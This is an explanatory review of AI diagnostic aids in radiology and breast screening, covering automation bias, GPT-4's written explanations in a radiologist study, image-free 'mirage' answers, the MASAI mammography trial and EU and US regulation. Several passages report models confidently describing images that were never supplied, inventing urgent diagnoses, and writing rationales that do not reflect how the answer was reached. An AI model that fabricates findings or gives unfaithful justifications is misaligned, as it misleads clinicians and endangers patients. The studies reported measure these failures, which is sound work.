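The advice in these experiments was wrong much more often than a hospital would want from a working product. Someone who sees an error in every third or fifth case has good reason to stay alert, while a doctor who sees one in every hundred may gradually stop checking. The experiments could therefore underestimate how much people would over-rely on a very accurate aid. They might also overestimate distrust, since frequent errors can put people off an aid, as they did with the students looking for soldiers.

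The kind of error an aid makes matters as well as the number. The aid in *Fool Me Once?* proposed a finding for every X-ray, so its wrong advice was always a false alarm. The experiment therefore can't show whether a heat map protects doctors from error when the aid misses a disease. Participants also judged only one finding at a time, and the team told them it might not be the most important one. A radiologist writing a report has to look for everything, and a vivid mark on one area might distract her from another.

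Workload could change the results in either direction. The participants in that study took three-minute breaks between sets, with an optional guided meditation. The text and heat map together added about 7 seconds per X-ray, which would come to about 12 minutes a day for someone reading 100. To save that time, a doctor in a hurry might skip the explanation, or she might read the text and not look closely at the X-ray.

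None of the diagnoses in these experiments affected a patient. Kayser and colleagues doubled the pay of the top 20% of participants to encourage effort, but a bonus does little to recreate the fear of missing a bleed. Yesil suggests that legal liability, interruptions and fatigue could make both over-reliance and under-reliance worse. For example, a doctor who overrules an alarm may have to justify herself if the alarm was right, so she may accept alarms she doubts.

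The studies also didn't follow doctors over months of use. A doctor might learn which findings the text is least reliable for as she gains experience, if she finds out what was wrong with her patients. She might equally stop reading it after the first week.

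## Radiology cases read with a language model's written reasoning

In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, written explanations made wrong advice harder to reject. But the participants weren't specialists, and the text only justified a finding that a classifier had already chosen. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, LMU Munich and partner institutions, 2026) tested radiologists, using a language model that produced both the diagnosis and the reasons for it.

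The 101 US radiologists had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz is multiple-choice, but the radiologists had to type their own diagnosis.

A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 (version 2024-02-15-preview), which had processed both the text and the images. Depending on the group, the team had asked it to diagnose the patient, to list and explain five possible diagnoses, or to diagnose the patient and explain the diagnosis step by step. The team left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

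| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% (first item) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns cover cases with correct explanations and cases with flawed ones.

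### Where the 12 points came from

LMU München's press release *Medizinische Diagnosen* reports that step-by-step explanations helped radiologists recognise errors. They did help compared with the list, but radiologists who received the brief answer followed wrong diagnoses just as rarely, so the longer reasoning doesn't seem to have helped radiologists catch more mistakes than the brief answer did.

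Most of the step-by-step group's advantage over the brief-answer group seems to come from cases where GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a brief answer. Radiologists followed those correct diagnoses about 92% and 89% of the time, respectively, as calculated from rounded percentages. Following correct advice therefore accounts for about 74% of all diagnoses in the step-by-step group (0.80 × 0.92) and 67% in the brief-answer group (0.75 × 0.89). This 7-point difference is nearly the whole 7.2-point gap between the groups. More than half of it arises because GPT-4 got one more case right when it had to reason.

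The team's own checks gave mixed results. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over the brief answer in a model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right (P = 0.016). But it had no significant advantage on the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the brief answer. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference.

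GPT-4 alone outperformed every group, so the radiologists would have done better by copying its answers. The step-by-step group rejected 70% of the wrong diagnoses, but because they typed their own answers, they could easily replace one wrong diagnosis with another. Out of every 100 diagnoses, GPT-4's advice was right for 80 and wrong for 20. The group got fewer than 80 right in total, about 74 of them by following right advice, so they found the right answer in at most about 6 of the 20 cases where the advice was wrong.

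The list did worst when its first item was wrong, even though the right diagnosis was second in three of those seven cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses. In their published example, a woman's eye melanoma has spread to her liver and spine. The list omits melanoma and starts with "metastatic carcinoma", which is the wrong type of cancer but correctly describes it as having spread. A partly correct diagnosis like this is probably harder to reject than one that doesn't fit the patient at all, which could explain part of the difference between formats.

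### How the reasons get written

A multimodal language model usually joins an image encoder to a language model. In LLaVA-Med, an open medical model, the encoder divides the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the kind of input the language model uses for words. The language model then computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

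A setting called temperature controls how often GPT-4 picks a less likely word. If two candidate words have scores of 2 and 1, the odds in favour of the first are e^(1/*T*) to 1, where *T* is the temperature. The odds are 2.7 to 1 at *T* = 1 and 4.2 to 1 at *T* = 0.7, the setting in the LMU experiment. GPT-4 could therefore have given different reasons for the same case on a second run.

Afroogh and colleagues call a model's justification of its own output a self-explanation. Training makes such text likely and useful to readers, but doesn't require it to match the calculations behind the answer. Each word can also depend only on the words before it. In the melanoma example, GPT-4's step-by-step answer opens with the diagnosis and then gives six reasons for it, so the written reasons can't have influenced the diagnosis. GPT-4 may have used the same findings internally, but the text doesn't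 prove it. Its brief answer to the same case, however, puts the findings first and the diagnosis last.

When the reasons come first, the model processes them before answering, so they can affect the answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested whether they did in two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. They had each model reason about a radiology question, changed one clinical detail in its reasoning, such as "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent", and made it continue from the altered text. If the reasoning drives the answer, the answer should change to the one the altered text implies.

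When researchers altered the written reasoning, LLaVA-Med's answer followed the change in 73.5% of eligible cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%. The reasoning therefore usually influenced the answer, but not always. Swapping left and right had the least effect in both models, which is worrying because confusing the two can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side. When the same altered text was presented as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33.3% of the time, so the result also depends heavily on how researchers run the test.

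A model's answer can follow from its written reasoning even when both have little to do with the image. In one study, LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every yes/no question about chest X-rays.

### Right answers without the right image

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) evaluates GPT-4V on 207 questions from the same quiz that supplied the LMU cases. GPT-4V chose the right option 81.6% of the time, about as often as physicians working without reference material (77.8%). But physicians found a flaw in its rationale for 35.5% of the right answers. The image description was wrong or incomplete for 27.2% of the right answers, the reasoning for 12.4% and the medical knowledge for 8.9%. On one question, GPT-4V counted three CT images where there were two. Usually only one physician judged each rationale, and when two judged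 the same image descriptions they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

A model can describe an image poorly and still reach the right diagnosis because the accompanying text often reveals so much. The text of the melanoma case already mentions the mass in the eye socket, the masses in the liver and the disease in the spine, so GPT-4 could have reached its diagnosis without the scan. *Advancing medical imaging with language models* describes an early test on published case conferences in which GPT-4V included the right diagnosis in 30% of cases with the images and 32% without them. OpenAI's later o3 scored 67% on the Japanese radiology board exam from the text alone and 72% with images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*.

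Newer models have the same problem. When Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. In a separate test with no image supplied, current models confidently described one more than 60% of the time, and the descriptions looked no different from descriptions of real images. The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on a held-out test without seeing an X-ray.

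The 70–80% figure is hard to interpret because guessing also earns points. A model that scores 70% on yes/no questions with images and guesses at random without them keeps 71% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues therefore also discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. On the remaining questions in a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 15.4%, compared with 61.5% on the full set. But this filter overcorrects. Random guessing would score 20% on these five-option questions, so the filter seems to have kept questions whose wording steers models towards a wrong answer.

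Swapping the image is a more direct test. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, repeated questions that a system had answered correctly, but with another patient's X-ray. Gemma 4, one of the better systems, changed 53.6% of these answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label and 22.3% when it had the same label. Gemma 4 evidently used the image, but it kept nearly half of its answers when they should have changed.

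Three other systems behaved similarly. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often regardless of the new X-ray's label, and LLaVA-Med never changed them. A medical language model that received only the question scored 55.3% overall, higher than both. Its advantage came partly from questions about findings that were always present, where it scored 91.8% by mostly answering yes.

### How accurate current models are on scans

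Models' accuracy on difficult cases has risen quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested models on 50 hard cases in September 2025. GPT-5 got 30% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, compared with 45% for radiology trainees and 83% for radiologists. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% right on the same cases.

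A second version has 200 cases and takes confidence into account. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Muse Spark 1.1. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists. With confidence included, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

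Models score higher if they say "I don't know" on cases they would otherwise get wrong. A model that answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 60% right would score 400, gaining 1,200 points for correct answers and losing 800 for wrong ones. If it said "I don't know" on half of the cases it would have got wrong, it would score 800 and beat every model in the test. Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to leave to a radiologist. Open models and those trained for medicine tended to answer nearly everything, often wrongly and with some confidence.

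Routine images are hard for the open models as well. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, two radiologists answered 86% and 82% of 200 chest X-ray questions correctly, while the systems answered 50% to 73% correctly. The open models are much better at reading a radiologist's report than at reading a scan. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B extracted findings from written CT reports with an AUC of 0.992, while the best of five models reached 0.821 on a set of brain MRI scans used to study motion artefacts.

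### Checking the patient instead of the model

A written explanation can help a radiologist even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. "I based this on the mass in the left kidney" is partly a claim about the model, which she can't check, but it also implies that the left kidney contains a mass, which she can check in the image. If the mass is there and she had overlooked it, the explanation has helped her find it. In the LMU München release, researcher Stefan Feuerriegel makes the related point that a good AI answer should be checkable as well as correct.

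The usefulness of checking a model's findings depends on how often its right diagnoses include false findings. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases. If it misdescribes the image about as often as GPT-4V did in the quiz, roughly 22 of the 80 right diagnoses will include a false finding. Suppose 12 of the 20 wrong diagnoses also include one.

| Result of the check | Cases | Diagnosis wrong | Share wrong |
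|---|---|---|---|
| Finding is not there | 34 | 12 | 35% |
| Finding is there | 66 | 8 | 12% |

A false finding in the model's written reasoning nearly triples the risk that its diagnosis is wrong, so the radiologist should read the scan again with particular care. But she shouldn't reject the diagnosis on that basis alone, since it is still right about two times in three.

The LMU radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the model's correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation was flawed and 90.8% when it was correct. They may have confirmed the diagnosis from the case itself and ignored the flaws, or they may have skimmed the explanation. The experiment can't distinguish the two. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that unfaithful explanations do little to help verify how a model reasons.

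A reader can't reliably check a model's written reasoning, or an arrow on an X-ray, unless she can see the finding herself. Among the nine physicians in the study by Jin and colleagues, those who answered more quiz questions correctly also found more flaws in GPT-4V's rationales (a rank correlation of 0.92). They had the official answers to check against, which a doctor with a new patient doesn't have. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a Korean study in which ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with a language model's help. The researchers concluded that expertise may protect against "persuasive but incorrect rationales". Fluent text misled lay people judging skin lesions, who lacked that expertise.

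Even an expert can check only what the model's written reasoning mentions. If it correctly describes a harmless cyst but leaves out a small tumour beside it, every statement will still match the scan. A finding copied from the referral note will also be on the scan, but confirming it adds nothing to what the referring doctor already knew. A true finding may also fit several diseases, so the radiologist has to know how to tell them apart.

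Confirming findings in individual patients also does not show how the model will behave elsewhere. A classifier that relied on side markers could have come with text that accurately described cloudy lungs in every COVID-19 patient. Radiologists would have confirmed the cloudiness, but the classifier would still have failed at a hospital with different markers. Developers have to test the model to find such a weakness, for example by swapping images as Lotfinia and colleagues did.

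The check also requires someone to open the scan. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image without attaching any image, 200 times for each kind, and it often named urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma. A radiologist looking at the scan would probably notice that the diagnosis didn't match it. If a hospital's software passes the text straight to another program, a failed upload could put an unfounded melanoma diagnosis in the patient's record.

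## Breast screening and whether trials can stand in for explanations

Some philosophers of medicine conclude that a black-box model needs proof that it works but not an explanation, since a hospital can check the model's results even though a radiologist may struggle to check its reasons. Breast screening is a good case for examining this view because researchers have tested AI for screening in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

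### Medicine's other black boxes

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this view reliabilism and traces it to the philosopher Alex John London (2019). London points out that medicine already depends on treatments whose workings are unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

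London therefore wants hospitals to judge a classifier as they judge a drug, preferably by a randomised trial, and to use it only for the task the trial covered. Such a trial assigns the treatment to patients at random, so the groups should be alike on average in age, illness and everything else. A clear difference in their results is then probably due to the treatment, whether or not anyone knows how it works.

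A well-known model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than others. These patients did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. Supporters of interpretable models say that people must be able to read a model to catch this problem. London replies that the model accurately predicted deaths under the usual care, and that nobody had validated it for deciding who should get that care. A trial of the model for that decision could also have revealed the problem, but only by exposing patients to it, so being able to read the model first is an advantage here.

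Grote also describes a broader version by Durán and Jongsma (2021), who give four grounds for believing a model's output: verification and validation, robustness tests, a record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. He finds these too vague to apply. Their formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model only slightly better than a bad one could count as reliable.

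Grote's main objection to London is that trial results generalize less well for classifiers than for drugs. A drug that works in a trial often works for similar patients elsewhere, but a classifier can fail at another hospital in the same city. His example is a network that outperformed eye specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease during development, but couldn't grade many of the photographs taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. The COVID-19 classifiers failed on new images for a different reason, their reliance on side markers. Testing on patients from the original hospitals would have revealed neither problem.

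This objection is a better argument for further testing than for explanations. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places, and the direct remedy is to test it in each one. Testing can't so easily answer another of his objections, that a trial measures a model's average performance while a doctor has to decide about one patient. If the trial is her only reason to trust the model, she has no way of knowing when to overrule it.

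### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries have too few breast radiologists to keep this up, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could take over some of the reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial neural network.

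Transpara gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. The latest results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026), add the interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

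| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

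Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women left some doubt about the increase in detection (P = 0.052). The full trial removed most of that doubt (P = 0.0021).

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include cancers that radiologists overlooked. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI if it raised the interval cancer rate by less than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore rules out an increase of 20%, but the reduction could easily be due to chance (P = 0.41).

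The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the AI group had only about 11 fewer, even though screening had found 76 more cancers in that group. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. The extra invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is what screening aims to find, but the trial hasn't yet shown how many women benefited from earlier treatment. Kristina Lång of the MASAI team said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers plan to follow the women through the next screening round.

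### How much explanation the radiologists had

The radiologists in MASAI received very little explanation from the AI. According to Lund University, it gave risk scores for sorting the examinations and marked suspicious findings. The marks only showed where to look, like the arrows in the chest X-ray experiment.

The result supports London's view, since a black box improved screening although nobody could follow its reasoning. But it doesn't show that the marks were unnecessary. The AI group differed from the control group in several ways, including who read which examination and what they saw on the screen, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. Lång said her team is now running the same AI on the control group's mammograms, which will let them compare how radiologists handle low-risk and high-risk examinations with and without its help.

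### A trial tests one way of working

Other breast screening trials used AI differently. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and a high AI score could send an examination to joint discussion even if no radiologist had selected it. One radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04). AI-STREAM took place in Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. The detection rate was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines these two trials with MASAI and gets a ratio of 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but advises against using the figure because the trials addressed different questions.

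The differences matter for safety as well as statistics. AI results can't influence a radiologist who hasn't seen them, so ScreenTrustCAD provides no evidence about how its radiologists would have reacted to AI marks on the screen.

Some proposals go further than any of these trials. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in which radiologists would read only the examinations that AI rated as high-risk. This could cut their reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. An explanation couldn't protect the women whose examinations went unread, because nobody would see it, so their safety would depend entirely on how well the system had been tested. The Norwegian study used past examinations, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram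 in MASAI, so neither study tested the effect of leaving examinations unread in actual screening.

Trials are also slow. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and its interval cancer results came out three years after the last women joined. A manufacturer may well have replaced its network by then, and someone has to judge whether the old result applies to the new version. A quick comparison on stored mammograms can show how the two versions score the same images, but not how radiologists will react to the new one.

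### Five cancers among 55 flagged women

False alarms make up an even larger share of alarms in breast screening than in the head-scan example, because the disease is rarer. Suppose 6 women in every 1,000 have breast cancer, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 5.4 of the 6 women with cancer and 5% of the 994 without it, which is 49.7. Only about one in ten of the 55 flagged women has cancer. For half of the flagged women to have cancer, the specificity would have to be about 99.5%.

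The classifier's silence is far more dependable. It leaves about 945 women unflagged, and 0.6 of them have cancer, or roughly one in 1,600.

A radiologist who knows all this still has to find the five among the 55, and a mark on the image at least gives her a place to check. In MASAI, 30% of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer, compared with 26% in the control group, so a recalled woman was, if anything, more likely to have cancer when AI was used.

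Unflagged examinations pose the opposite problem, because the classifier is so rarely wrong about them that she may gradually stop searching them thoroughly.

### When the aid misleads the reader

Radiologists do follow wrong advice about mammograms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced only about 46%. A wrong rating doesn't always change the patient's care, since two neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step.

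AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a later experiment, which a University of Nottingham team published in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marked suspicious regions. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it.

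Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, their gaze paused 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without, and each pause was slightly shorter with AI. Over 25 seconds that is about 11 pauses instead of 12, which seems too small a change to account for so many missed cancers. Perhaps readers looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. Or they may have searched the rest of the breast as usual but skipped the area with the cancer, which an average over the whole image could hide.

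Part of the drop may have another cause. The readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, which raised specificity on those cases from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did when the AI showed three marks scored 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured them. Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity as well.

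All of this is consistent with MASAI. If an AI misses 0.6 cancers per 1,000 women, and radiologists then find 39% of those instead of 71%, they miss about 0.2 more cancers per 1,000. MASAI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group. A screening programme can therefore find more cancers overall while its AI leads radiologists to miss a few that they would have found alone, and nobody can identify those women from a trial that reports only the total.

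### Why a missed cancer leaves nothing to explain

The tool in the eye-tracking study marked only regions that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a cancer that scored 9 would be left unmarked, as would healthy tissue that scored 1. Without a mark to check, the radiologist must search the entire image as she would without AI. The same applies to the normal X-ray in the arrow study.

A more detailed explanation doesn't solve this problem. If the network failed to respond to a tumour, a heat map is unlikely to highlight it, and a written explanation would probably repeat the mistake by reporting no suspicious masses.

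Developers could lower the threshold to mark more faint cancers. But most of the additional marks would be false alarms, and readers in the eye-tracking study took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none. A model like AsymMirai has a small advantage because it always identifies the area where the two breasts differ most, even when the risk score is low. That gives the radiologist one place to check, although the cancer may be somewhere else.

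### Do explanations make wrong advice easier to reject?

Explanations are more likely to help when the wrong advice concerns something visible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, once alone, once with an AI's rating, and once with the rating plus a Grad-CAM heat map. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. The radiologists saw the rating before making their own judgement in half of these cases and afterwards in the other half.

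| When the altered rating appeared | Biased decisions, rating only | Biased decisions, with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's judgement | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| After it | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The heat maps appeared to halve the number of biased decisions, and the least experienced radiologists benefited most. But the heat maps were always shown last, as the explanations were in the melanoma studies. By then the radiologists had already seen many doubtful ratings and may have grown more wary.

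The way the researchers made the errors may also have made them easier to catch. They altered the rating, but the heat map presumably still came from the original network. If the network had found a suspicious mass and the researchers lowered its rating, the map would still have highlighted the mass, in conflict with the new rating. When a network makes its own mistake, the map comes from the same faulty calculation. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, heat maps looked much the same for right and wrong results, so real errors could be considerably harder to catch than these artificial ones.

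In another experiment, more explanation went with lower accuracy. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, with an AI that was right 81% of the time. The clinicians classified ten images at each stage and got more information each time. One passage calls the images mammograms, but the AI was trained on breast ultrasound images, and a second paper on the experiment, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), says that participants diagnosed ultrasound images.

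| Information from the AI | Accuracy | Difference from diagnosis only |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% | – |
| Probabilities added | 74.1% | +0.5 points (P = 0.835) |
| Tumour location added | 66.3% | −7.3 points (P = 0.005) |
| Location with confidence levels | 66.8% | −6.8 points (P = 0.009) |

Trust didn't change significantly between the stages. Clinicians took longer and found the AI harder to understand when it gave the most detailed explanation. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that designers should be cautious about adding explanations, and that the plain diagnosis was the best of the four designs overall.

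The evidence for a harmful effect is weaker than the P values suggest. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so clinicians may have been tired by the later ones. A drop of 7 points is also less than one image in ten, so slightly harder images at the later stages, or one more mistake by the AI, could have produced it.

The second paper seems to analyse the same 28 clinicians. It reports that accuracy was 1.5 points lower when the AI displayed high confidence (P = 0.020), and suggests that clinicians may have relied on it too much. Accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the AI displayed low confidence, but this larger difference wasn't significant (P = 0.675). For both results to be correct, the second estimate would have to be about 30 times less precise than the first, so the two P values may have been swapped. If so, the significant drop occurred when confidence was low, which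 is unsurprising because an AI tends to be unsure about images that are hard to diagnose. It is easier to accept the finding that clinicians trusted the AI less and took longer when its confidence was low, which is roughly the effect a confidence score should have.

### What European and American rules require

The EU's AI Act generally treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside safety assessment. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limitations, but they must describe features that help explain its output only "where applicable".

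Article 14 requires that people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. The article specifically mentions the danger of automation bias. It refers to interpretation tools as something to take into account but does not require every system to have one.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

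Neither article requires a heat map or a written reason for each mammogram. A regulator could argue that a radiologist can't interpret a risk score appropriately on its own, but a manufacturer could answer that good instructions and published error rates are enough. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but it covers a separate list of uses, such as credit scoring and hiring. It doesn't extend to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

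Grote notes that the US Food and Drug Administration treats medical AI as a device in a similar category to ultrasound or X-ray equipment and evaluates it in the same way. The agency doesn't require an explanation of each output. It also doesn't generally insist on the kind of trial that London recommends, since manufacturers can often get clearance by showing that a product is as safe and effective as one already on the market.

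Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a mammography classifier needs review by the Food and Drug Administration even if doctors can see the basis for its output.

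## Reviews and tested remedies for misplaced trust

In breast imaging, heat maps appeared to halve biased decisions in one experiment, while showing the tumour's location seemed to lower accuracy in another. Neither experiment had more than 28 readers, so chance and differences in design could account for much of the disagreement. Reviews that pool many experiments should be more reliable. The most relevant one, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The table shows the direction of the effect in studies that measured an outcome directly.

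| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic performance | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### What the counts hide

The second row mixes two comparisons. A study could count as positive because doctors who saw the AI's predictions with explanations did better than doctors who saw only the predictions, or because they did better than doctors with no AI. For example, the review counts the experiment with neurosurgeons as positive, although nearly all the improvement came from the prediction without an explanation. The review acknowledges this when it discusses the experiment in detail, and adds that 31% of the changes prompted by the explanations were wrong.

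The third row is short because few researchers checked what happened when the advice was wrong. Without that check, an explanation seems to improve doctors' judgement even if it only makes them agree more often with an aid that is usually right. In one of the two negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. The review also mentions a larger experiment than most, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps did not reduce over-reliance. It left this experiment out of its counts because people, not an AI, had designed the explanations.

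The studies are mostly small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the review rates about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias. If ten doctors each read 20 images in each of two conditions and are right about 80% of the time, chance will often produce a difference of four percentage points between the conditions. Only four studies took place in real or nearly real clinical settings. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM maps with AI predictions for COVID-19 X-rays and did not change their diagnoses. Another reported significantly better diagnosis at three centres.

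The review presents similar cases and counterfactual images as more promising than heat maps. Its strongest evidence is a randomised experiment with 118 participants, who trusted counterfactuals more and found them more satisfying. But the participants weren't experts, and their higher trust isn't evidence of better judgement.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed only trust and included ten studies, seven of them on medical images. Explanations increased trust in four of the seven. The largest of these four was a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust AI if its results seemed explainable to them. In another, 70% of participants agreed that explanations of pathology images had raised their trust. These opinions are weaker evidence than a comparison of people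 who did and didn't get explanations. The largest experiment among the seven, the arrow study by Gaube and colleagues, made that comparison and found little or no effect on trust.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also reviewed a study on chemotherapy prescriptions, in which 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations.

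### When a person and an AI beat both

Hospitals considering an AI aid may want to know whether doctors using it do better than the AI alone, as well as better than unaided doctors. If the AI alone would do better, the doctor's involvement lowers accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

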